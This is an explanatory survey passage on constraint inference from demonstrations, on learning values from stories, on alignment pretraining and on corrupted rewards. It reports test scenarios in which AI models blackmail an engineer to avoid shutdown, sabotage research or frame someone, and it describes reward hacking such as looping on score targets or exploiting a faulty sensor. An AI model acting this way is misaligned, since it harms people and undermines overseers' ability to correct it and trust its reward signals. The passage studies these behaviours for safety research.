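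Recovering a constraint exactly would take a wide variety of tasks. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, it requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each expert must have given up some reward because of the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions would need 400 expert policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same source as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learner does about as well as the experts on average, in both reward and safety.

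The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. When the hidden constraint was a speed limit or a boundary line, the method recovered it if the researchers restricted it to simple functions of the relevant variable. In a harder test, the ant had to cross a maze. It could walk through the walls, but doing so incurred a penalty hidden from the learner. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different starting points and goals. Learning from all ten together recovered most of the maze, but learning from one task produced walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work either.

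### The wall or the braking distance

In the corridor, the game penalized the ice as well as the drop, although the ice itself harms nobody. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is to be expected in general. Under certain conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, which contains both the failure set, such as the positions of the trees in a forest, and every state from which the driver can no longer avoid a tree. Researchers had commonly assumed that it recovers only the failure set.

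Their lemma compares two experts who pursue the same objective P. One must never enter the failure set F, and the other must never enter its tube, BRT(F):

$$\arg\max_{\pi:\ \text{never in }F}P(\pi)\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi:\ \text{never in BRT}(F)}P(\pi)$$

An expert who enters the tube will later enter the failure set, so an expert who always avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. Conversely, the tube contains the failure set, so anyone who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set. The two rules therefore allow exactly the same policies and have the same best ones. In the corridor, "never fall" and "never step on the ice" lead to the same walks, so no number of safe walks can show which rule the walker had in mind.

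The lemma shows only that the two sets are indistinguishable. A further theorem shows why the learner ends up with the larger one. It concerns the first round of the game, when there is no constraint yet. The policy earns a bonus for randomness (entropy), so it visits every state at least occasionally. The learner then trains a classifier to distinguish states visited by this policy from states visited by the expert. If ρ<sub>0</sub>(s) and ρ<sub>E</sub>(s) are the shares of time that the policy and the expert spend in state s, the best possible classifier gives the score

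$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

A state where the policy spends 2% of its time and the expert spends 4% scores log(2/4), or about −0.7. A state the expert never visits has an infinite score, which marks it as forbidden. The expert never enters the tube, so every state in it is forbidden.

For the forbidden set to equal the tube, the expert must also visit every state outside the tube. In the theorem, this is guaranteed because the expert receives the same bonus for randomness. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and no restriction on the form of the constraint. Real experts don't visit every safe state, and most keep some distance from the point of no return, so the learned set will usually be larger than the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that many tasks together can provide the coverage that one expert lacks.

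The expert must also accept no risk. In the slippery corridor, where turning back on square 4 fails one time in five, such an expert stays off square 4. The learned set then contains square 4, the ice and the drop, which is the tube for that corridor. If the expert sometimes enters square 4 and turns back safely, the learner will treat the square as allowed.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that must drive around a circular obstacle in a strong wind. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver changes it. An agile version of the car can add or subtract up to 1.5 from this speed, and a sluggish version only 0.7. The wind pushes at up to 0.6 along each axis.

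When the agile car faces the obstacle and reverses as hard as possible, it moves away at 0.9, faster than the wind can push it forward. The sluggish car reverses at only 0.1, so a gust blowing straight toward the obstacle still carries it forward at 0.5. The sluggish car therefore has a much larger region from which a crash is unavoidable in the worst case.

The researchers trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal, then ran the game of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations. They separately calculated the true tube on a grid of eight million points. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that few experts visited. The experiment covers one simple system with three variables, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how closely the result holds for complicated robots.

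It also suggests that the distinction had gone unnoticed because earlier studies often used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) simulates a system that can stop instantly, so the tube is just the obstacle. A safety filter built from the learned constraint kept the system out of the obstacle, while filters learned from demonstrations by two earlier methods did not.

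### A car with different brakes

A tube depends on what the vehicle can do, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another. A car with speed v that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s². If experts drive this car toward a wall and always stop in time, a learner with enough demonstrations will forbid being closer than 10 metres to the wall at that speed. The table shows the effect of this rule on other cars travelling at 10 m/s.

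| Brakes | Stopping distance | 7 m from the wall | 15 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | Forbidden, correctly | Allowed, but the car will crash |
| 5 m/s² (the experts' car) | 10 m | Forbidden, correctly | Allowed, correctly |
| 10 m/s² | 5 m | Forbidden, though the car could stop | Allowed, correctly |

The rule forbids touching the wall at any speed above zero. It is unsafe for the car with weak brakes if a monitor only checks whether the current state is allowed, because the car can pass the check at 15 metres and be unable to stop in time. A planner with a model of the car's own brakes can use the same rule safely, because it looks ahead and starts braking at 20 metres.

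The less agile car in this example is not overly cautious, although Qadri and colleagues write that a less agile vehicle with such a constraint will be. Twenty metres is exactly where the car would have to brake if it knew only about the wall. By the reasoning behind their lemma, avoiding the learned set and avoiding the wall permit the same policies, because the learned set contains the wall and lies inside the weaker car's own tube.

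Planning ahead doesn't help the car with strong brakes, because the learned rule no longer specifies where the wall is. The car has to stay 10 metres away although 5 would be enough. Qadri and colleagues compare this with learning a value function instead of a reward function, which makes it easier to find a good policy in one setting but harder to transfer what the agent learned to another.

They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all of them must avoid. For the three cars in the table, the forbidden region at 10 m/s would still extend 5 metres from the wall. It shrinks to the wall itself only if some of the vehicles can stop almost instantly.

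### A learned penalty instead of a constraint

The game of Kim and colleagues has a third adjustable quantity, the multiplier λ in r − λc, which the learner has to find each time it trains a policy under a constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this may be unnecessary. Doubling c and halving λ gives the same result, so if the learner can scale c freely, it doesn't need λ. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a penalty added to the known reward.

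On five simulated robot tasks, most of them with a simple forbidden zone, the improved version earned more reward before the first violation than an established constraint-learning method, and it generally broke the constraint in fewer episodes. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the simplification may not be the only reason for the better results.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) agree in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simpler method learns from less data. Their upper bound on the number of samples is lower for this method by a factor of about 1/(1−γ)², or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But they show that a penalty learned in one environment can be unsafe in a new one.

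Suppose one path has a reward of 2 but crosses a forbidden state, and another has a reward of 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains this choice, since it reduces the first path's value to 0.5. But if the rewards change to 2.5 and 0.5, the same penalty leaves the forbidden path worth 1 and the safe one 0.5, so the agent takes the forbidden path. With a strict ban on the state, the agent would still take the safe path.

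Yue and colleagues found the same in four small gridworlds. They raised random movement from 5% to 10% and the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15. The transferred penalties led to unsafe policies in the new versions, while the transferred constraints kept the agent safe.

The two teams disagree less than it seems. Hugessen and colleagues say that a penalty learned their way can still serve as a constraint in a new task, provided the learner finds a new multiplier for it. The failures that Yue and colleagues report come from keeping the penalty at its old size. Yue and colleagues' own guarantee for constraints covers only strict bans on states that are off limits in both the old and the new environment. It doesn't cover the states between 10 and 20 metres from the wall for the car with weak brakes, because those states were fine for the experts' car.

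### When nobody knows what the experts wanted

Everything so far depends on knowing the expert's reward. If a driver avoids a shortcut because it is noisy, a learner that models the driver as caring only about time will infer that the shortcut is dangerous. Drivers also have different destinations and tastes, which nobody records.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do not use the reward. They describe each expert by the average totals of certain features and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose one safe driver spends on average 20 seconds per trip above a certain speed and no time close to the car ahead, while another spends no time above that speed and 8 seconds close to the car ahead. A new policy that averages 10 seconds and 4 seconds must also be safe, whatever the weights are,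 because its average cost is halfway between two acceptable ones.

Their method, CoCoRL, allows every policy whose averages are a mixture of the experts' averages. The experts don't have to be good at their tasks, only safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. A policy that averages 20 seconds and 8 seconds might be harmless, but the demonstrations are also consistent with a constraint that forbids it.

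They also give a reason to infer constraints rather than a reward. In the earlier example with a cost limit of 0.1, the best permitted policy went for the coin in one walk out of ten. No ordinary reward makes this the only optimal policy. Under such a reward, the coin is worth taking every time, never worth taking, or exactly as good to take as to leave. In the last case, an agent that always takes it is also optimal.

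In tests on 10-by-10 grids, CoCoRL's policies were always safe, while none of the methods based on inferred rewards produced safe policies. Lindner and colleagues also simulated a road junction. In one test, they learned constraints from cars that turned left or right and applied them to a car that had to go straight. In another, they learned constraints from very defensive drivers and applied them in traffic with aggressive drivers. CoCoRL remained safe in both tests, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it couldn't find an acceptable policy, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction and stayed there. The reward-based method mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

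These constraints still worked when the traffic changed, partly because their features included indicators for crashing and for leaving the road. The researchers had in effect specified the failure set by hand. A policy that never crashes satisfies such a constraint whatever the other drivers do, and the planner has to work out which states lead to a crash. Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on a particular vehicle. However, someone has to know in advance which features matter.

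Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe and may therefore do very badly on a new task. CoCoRL can produce some new behaviour, as it did with the car that went straight on, but the objection holds for tasks that require combinations of features far from anything the experts did. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming more, namely a known reward and a reasonable set of candidate constraints.

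### What safe records leave out

Experts also make mistakes. The method of Scobee and Sastry can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates, so if 99 people walk around a flower bed and one cuts across it, the method can't learn that crossing is forbidden. Later methods tolerate mistakes better. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the noisy experts and was just as safe. Hugessen and colleagues got an encouraging result, though on only one task, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained on data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the rule, and the final policies hardly ever broke it.

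Selection is harder to correct for. Suppose 100 people turn back on square 4 of the slippery corridor and 20 of them fall. If someone removes the falls to leave only safe demonstrations, the remaining 80 walks make the square look harmless. As a partial correction, Scobee and Sastry suggest expecting risky actions to appear in such records less often than people take them. But the learner can only make this correction if it already knows how likely each action is to end badly.

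*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that uses only safe demonstrations. The method learns from them how the system moves, then generates imaginary trajectories that would have earned more reward than the expert's. It treats the expert's failure to take these trajectories as evidence of a constraint, and it doesn't need an agent to practise in a simulator. In simulation, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data. However, it learns its model of the system only from safe behaviour, so the model may be least accurate for the dangerous motions it has to predict.

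*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses a form of Q-learning to estimate how safe individual states are, without reconstructing the constraint. The estimates cover states that no demonstration visits, so that an agent in an unfamiliar state can head back toward safe ones.

Demonstrations can also include failures. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) trains a simulated racing car on successful and failed runs. Every state in a successful run counts as safe, because the car reached its target from there. The states in a failed run count as unsafe unless they lie among nearby states known to be safe. In the corridor, a walk that ends in a fall passes through squares 1 to 5, but successful walks have also visited squares 1 to 4, so only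 square 5, the ice, counts as unsafe. The car broke its constraints less often than one trained by plain imitation, both when it was given its exact state and when it relied on camera images.

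## Learning values from stories

To record a failed run for the racing car, someone has to crash it, even if only in a simulator. A story can describe a crash, the decision that led to it and what happened afterwards without anyone having to drive. In a story about the corridor, a walker might step onto the ice to get the coin, thinking she could grab it and step back. She would start to slide at once and be unable to stop, whatever she tried.

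A reward of −1 for the fall marks only the last step. The story gives, in order, the choice, the reason for it and the moment when escape became impossible. A reader who has never seen the corridor can work out that the ice is a dead end and that the walker should have turned back before reaching it. But this works only if the story is true and the learner understands it. Stories can also serve as a check on a faulty reward signal, as the next section explains.

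In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) treats the actions of fictional characters as demonstrations of acceptable behaviour in hypothetical situations. Unlike a recorded demonstration, a story can include what a character was thinking. It can also contain actions the agent cannot perform, and it usually leaves out what the author expects readers to know already.

### From stories to a plot graph

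Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, argued that programmers can't list every human value in advance, so agents should learn values and could do so from stories. Their method, later named Quixote, starts with many short stories about the same task, written by paid online workers.

These stories differ in wording, skip steps and contain mistakes. A program therefore combines them into a *plot graph*. It groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that don't fit any group. Then it compares the events in pairs to find out which come before others and which never occur in the same story. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define the result as

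$$G=\langle E,P,M\rangle$$

where E is the set of events, P lists which events must come before which others, and M lists the pairs that exclude each other. For a trip to the pharmacy, withdrawing money has to come at some point before buying medicine, and buying the strong medicine excludes buying the weak one.

A plot graph allows many stories, including some that nobody wrote. The program arranges them in a *trajectory tree*, in which every path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story. Each node represents everything that has happened so far, and the agent's current node becomes part of its state. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl point out in *Learning from Stories* that without this record, an agent rewarded for entering a building could walk in and out forever to collect the reward repeatedly.

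The tree then provides the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}10\times(\text{share of stories that contain the event}) & \text{if the action completes a next event in the tree}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Events that appear in more stories get more weight, on the assumption that storytellers rarely leave out important events. Harrison and Riedl chose the value 10 by hand and know of no general method for setting it.

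### Buying or stealing the medicine

The method was tested in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home, preferably the strong kind, which requires money and a prescription. A medical examination fails to produce a prescription one time in four. The agent can also steal what it needs, and if it is rewarded only for bringing the strong medicine home, it will tend to steal because that takes the fewest actions.

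For this test, the researchers drew the plot graph themselves instead of collecting stories. The graph allowed 213 stories, which made a tree of 827 nodes. After 200,000 training episodes, the agent went to the clinic, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, as happens one time in 16, it bought the weak medicine.

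A rough calculation shows why the agent stopped stealing. Suppose buying the medicine takes 30 steps. Eight of them complete story events and earn 8 points each on average, while the other 22 earn −1 each, so the return is 64 − 22 = 42. Stealing takes 12 steps, but only the first, leaving the house, is part of a story. That step earns 10 points and the other 11 earn −1 each, so the return is 10 − 11 = −1.

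However, this reward does not rule out theft. The agent loses 1 point for stealing, the same as for a step in the wrong direction. If the designer raised the penalty for a step outside the story from 1 point to 5, buying would return −46 and stealing −45, and the agent would steal again. The learned penalties in the previous section could fail in the same way when rewards changed.

All 213 stories described acceptable trips. A story can show how a disaster comes about, but none of these did, so the agent learned what to do rather than what to avoid.

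### Sixty stories about a bank robbery

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 real crowdsourced stories about John robbing a bank where Sally is the teller. The virtual bank had 97 possible actions for John, Sally and the police, and one agent chose among all of them.

At first, the agent had no story to follow. When it was rewarded for reaching any ending, it had the police arrest John before he took anything. When it was rewarded for John leaving with the money, it had him walk in, open the cash register, take the money and leave without dealing with anybody. When the rewards came from the stories, and the researchers matched story events to actions by hand, the agent acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots from start to finish.

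Automatic matching worked less well. The program compared the wording of each event with the name of each action and accepted any pair above a chosen similarity. A strict threshold left only three plots, and the police no longer appeared in the robbery. A loose one left 2,936 plots but matched events with unrelated actions, so John collected rewards for many different events by showing Sally his gun. This still met the researchers' definition of "consistent" with the stories, because the matched events formed a valid plot and the definition doesn't cover whether the agent's behaviour makes sense.

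### Goofus and Gallant

A plot graph covers one task. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) wanted norms that an agent could use across tasks, and they took them from an American children's comic, *Goofus & Gallant*. In each strip, Gallant behaves properly and Goofus behaves badly in the same everyday situation, so the behavior is already labeled as good or bad. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the other half.

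BERT, an early language model, was right 61.4% of the time before training on the comic and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic only 81.8% of the time, so BERT may have learned something about how the comic is written as well as about manners.

The harder test was to judge other texts. One set came from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plot ideas, and another from summaries of science fiction series.

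| Test sentences | Trained on the comic only | With further training on similar text |
|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 90.8% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction summaries | 65.0% | 87.4% |

The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look. The published precision and recall figures imply that about three-quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always chose the more common label would also have scored about 74%. For science fiction, it would have scored about 62%. Other measures show that the network learned something from the comic that it could use in other settings, but a modest amount of labelled text from the new setting helped far more.

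Frazier and colleagues meant the classifier to serve as a *prior*, an initial estimate of which actions are acceptable before the agent has any experience. An agent in Pharmacy World could, for example, describe each available action in a sentence and lower the probability of those the classifier labels unacceptable. The agent could then use demonstrations to correct the prior where it is wrong. Researchers have since built agents that use such priors to choose actions in text-based games.

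### One story instead of dozens

*Story Shaping* reduced the requirement to a single story. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) let an agent play text games while a program converted both the story and the game into lists of simple facts, such as "you, drink, coffee". The agent received extra reward whenever its actions added a fact that was also in the story's list:

$$r'_t=r_t+\alpha\,r^{s}_t+\beta\,r^{e}_t$$

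Here r is the game's own reward, r<sup>s</sup> counts new facts that match the story, r<sup>e</sup> rewards exploration, and α and β are the weights.

In the game *9:05*, the player has to get up and go to work. An agent trained without a story won in about 7 steps by leaving almost at once. An agent trained with a story about a morning routine took about 16 steps and did things like showering first. Both won every time. The "commonsense score" rose from 0.40 to 3.90 out of 4 with the story, but this score is the story reward that the agent was trained to maximize, so a high score was expected. Human readers' judgements are better evidence. In *9:05*, 64% of them saw more common sense in the story-trained agent and 9% saw more in the agent trained without a story. The result was similar in a shopping game, but in a game about visiting a doctor the difference was too small to be reliable.

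Stories that ChatGPT wrote without knowing the games also worked, although they mentioned objects that didn't exist in the games. One reason is that Peng and colleagues ignored the order of events, since the agent could learn by trial and error which order worked. This makes the method flexible, but "pay, then take the clothes" and "take the clothes, then pay" produce the same list of facts.

### What language models read about AI

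Current language models train directly on text, so they don't need plot graphs or lists of facts. Their training data includes a lot of web text about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive systems. A model that learns from this text how an AI assistant is likely to behave may behave that way itself. Researchers call the harmful version of this effect *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about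 1% of the training text. One model's documents showed the AI systems making harmful choices, while the other's showed them making good choices and explained why they rejected the alternative. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

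| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples extended to new questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI. All four models then went through the same *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the earlier training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The added documents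 lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. They trained each version only once, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. They also found that the good examples did not protect a model from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

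### Fictional examples for Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments on much larger models at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known test, a model reading a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The model could blackmail the engineer to prevent the shutdown. In other tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

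The researchers suspected that their earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, hadn't covered such situations. In that case, the model would treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act like the AI systems it had read about. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

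They therefore trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think, behave and rank its goals) and on fictional stories about AI systems that live up to it. They then gave the model a short round of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how the AI character set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Some of the reduction may come from the additional text, since larger document collections also lowered the blackmail rate. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and think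 that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. This matters because a change in how a model predicts AI characters will behave would be of little use if later rewards erased it.

### Rules, reasons and consequences

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether good examples work better when they include reasons. They generated situations much like those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. Some of these responses were written under instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethical obligations, which the researchers removed before training. In another dataset, a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave a careful answer in line with the constitution.

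| Training data | Average misaligned behaviour in three tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with a tenth as much data as the first two sets | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Examples that showed only the right action helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Similar examples that also gave reasons helped much more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did not resemble the tests, so it is more likely to help in situations nobody has thought of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training close to a test. It had trained on situations like these and almost never resorted to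 blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The last row makes the explanation less certain. Without the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, almost all of the benefit disappeared, even though the answers were still advice about difficult choices. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to matter a lot. The reasoned examples may also have differed from the plain ones in tone or caution.

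None of these experiments compared a bare list of rules with the same rules plus reasons. The constitution documents come closest to stating rules, and adding stories to them helped, but the stories differed from the documents in several ways at once. The evidence that showing consequences helps is even weaker, because neither team compared stories in which a bad choice leads to harm with the same stories cut off before the harm. The tests also don't require foresight, since blackmail is recognisably wrong when the model commits it. No one has tested whether stories can teach a model to notice an ordinary-looking step that makes later harm unavoidable, like the step onto the ice.

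### Driving lessons

A story can treat "She drove home carefully" as a single event, but the drive involves thousands of small movements of the wheel and pedals. No story about a careful driver would teach a learner that one car needs 10 metres to stop and another needs 20. In Quixote, the story supplies the main events, and the agent learns by trial and error how to get from one to the next. This works in a simulator, but on a road the dangerous mistakes happen between those events, where the story offers no guidance.

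Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used records of ordinary behaviour instead, assuming that most people act ethically whatever their goals. Their agent receives a penalty if it favours an action that people almost never choose in that state, and a bonus for an action that it neglects but people strongly prefer. In one test, a robot crossed a room to fetch milk. With this extra reward, it stepped on fewer babies and comforted more crying ones than an agent that only minimised its steps. Wu and Lin also built driving tasks with injured cats in the road. Records of behaviour provide the detail that stories lack, but the "people" in these experiments were simulated walkers programmed to follow the ethical rules 95% of the time.

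### Robbers, thieves and newsworthy events

People tell stories about unusual events. In Riedl's example, a news report about a bank robbery includes what made that robbery newsworthy and omits what all robberies have in common. A learner could easily mistake the unusual details for typical ones. Riedl suggests asking people for typical stories or using children's books, many of which explain what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school.

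Typical behaviour isn't always right. Quixote gives more weight to events that more storytellers mention, so its weights reflect how people expect a task to go. Frazier and colleagues asked the people who labelled the *Plotto* sentences to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. They also removed openly racist or misogynistic plots before the learner used the stories, and noted that the comic reflects American norms.

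Stories in which villains succeed are a related problem. In a 2016 press release, Georgia Tech explained that Quixote learns to act like the protagonist of a story rather than the antagonist. But the protagonist of the 60 crowdsourced stories was a bank robber, and the agent learned to rob the bank. Story Shaping worked just as well with a story about a thief or a thug. When asked to pick the agent trained on the thug's story, 73% of readers chose correctly, and the agent completed its game every time. These methods reproduce whatever behaviour the story contains, so the person who selects the story has to make the moral judgement.

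*Goofus & Gallant* avoids the problem by labelling every action. The language-model studies suggest that a bad example can also be useful if the text shows why it is bad. In many of the good documents that Tice and colleagues used, the AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it. The model trained on ordinary text plus only documents about harmful AI behaviour ended up slightly less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour the model has already learned to represent. But when Tice and colleagues added the harmful documents only late in training, misalignment increased, and the increase lasted through post-training. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data, mostly fiction and role-play, can pass a safety screen and still make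 a model misaligned.

### When the same action is right or wrong

Walking out of a pharmacy with medicine is theft unless the person has paid for it. The last action looks the same in both cases, so a reward for that action alone can't distinguish them unless the state records the payment. Wu and Lin cite other researchers' objection that inferring rewards from behaviour fails for norms with a complicated structure in time. They reply that old behaviour data can be continually replaced with new data. This helps with norms that change over the years, but not with norms that depend on what the agent did five minutes ago.

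Quixote's trajectory tree solves this problem because each node records the whole story so far. However, the agent has to learn what to do at every node, which takes a lot of training, and the method covers only the histories in the tree. The later methods lack this advantage. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier evaluates one sentence at a time, and Story Shaping does not account for the order of events.

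A language model reads the earlier part of a conversation or task before it chooses its next action, so it can take history into account without a tree. The questions that Tice and colleagues used barely test this ability, because each one describes a situation in a few sentences and asks for a single choice. The blackmail scenario requires the model to combine information from several emails, but blackmail would be wrong in almost any order of events.

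## Checking a faulty reward signal against other evidence

The rewards in the corridor are correct, although they give no warning about the ice. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor on square 2 reports a reward of 1 whenever the agent arrives there, even though nothing good has happened. An agent that maximises its return will step on and off square 2 forever, and more practice will just make it better at this.

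*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in general. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high score while it lost every race. In another, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because its sensor short-circuits there. A more capable agent might take over its reward channel on purpose.

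### True and observed rewards

In a *corrupt-reward decision problem*, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward R̂(s), which the agent receives. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C<sub>s</sub> connects them:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

C<sub>s</sub> leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. The agent sees only observed rewards, but its regret is the *true* reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the problem exactly.

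Random noise in a reward averages out over many visits, but the shower produces the same wrong number every time. An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only by visiting that state, so Everitt and colleagues call every state in ordinary reinforcement learning *self-observing*, whether its reward is corrupt or not. If a state's observed reward is too high, the learner gets no evidence from other states that could reveal the error. Recording whole trajectories doesn't help, because each recorded reward still comes from the sensor in the state where the agent received it.

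### A world and its mirror image

If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues prove this "no free lunch" theorem by pairing each world with a mirror image, in which each state's true reward changes from Ṙ(s) to 1 − Ṙ(s). The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change and then applies the original corruption. The agent therefore observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds.

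Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the original world earns a true return of 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 70 has a regret of 20. In the mirror world, the same behaviour earns 100 − 70 = 30, while the best policy earns 100 − 10 = 90, so the regret is 60. The two regrets add up to 80 whatever the agent does, so its regret is at least 40 in one of the worlds. The robot in the shower faces the same problem, because if it leaves to bake cakes, it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the faulty one.

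The theorem allows any corruption, which is unrealistic. But Everitt and colleagues also construct problems with at most two corrupt states, where many states have high rewards and the learner can go to any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, even a learner that knows about the corruption and uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. It settles in the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will correct the mistake.

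### Reports from another state

With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state receives evidence about the reward of another. In state s, the agent sees a pair (s′, R̂<sub>s</sub>(s′)), where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂<sub>s</sub>(s′) is its reward as reported in s. The report is blank if s has no information about s′. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on the state in which the agent receives a report, so a state where the channel works gives correct reports about every state it has information about.

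The example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means that state 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 has a reward of 1.

| Learner | Report in state 1 | Report in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

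At most one state is corrupt, so the ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both reports wrong. If state 2 is corrupt, the truth could be (0, 0), and if state 1 is corrupt, it could be (1, 1). The decoupled learner has two complete reports, both (0, 1). Any other answer would make both reports wrong, so the learner can conclude that (0, 1) is correct.

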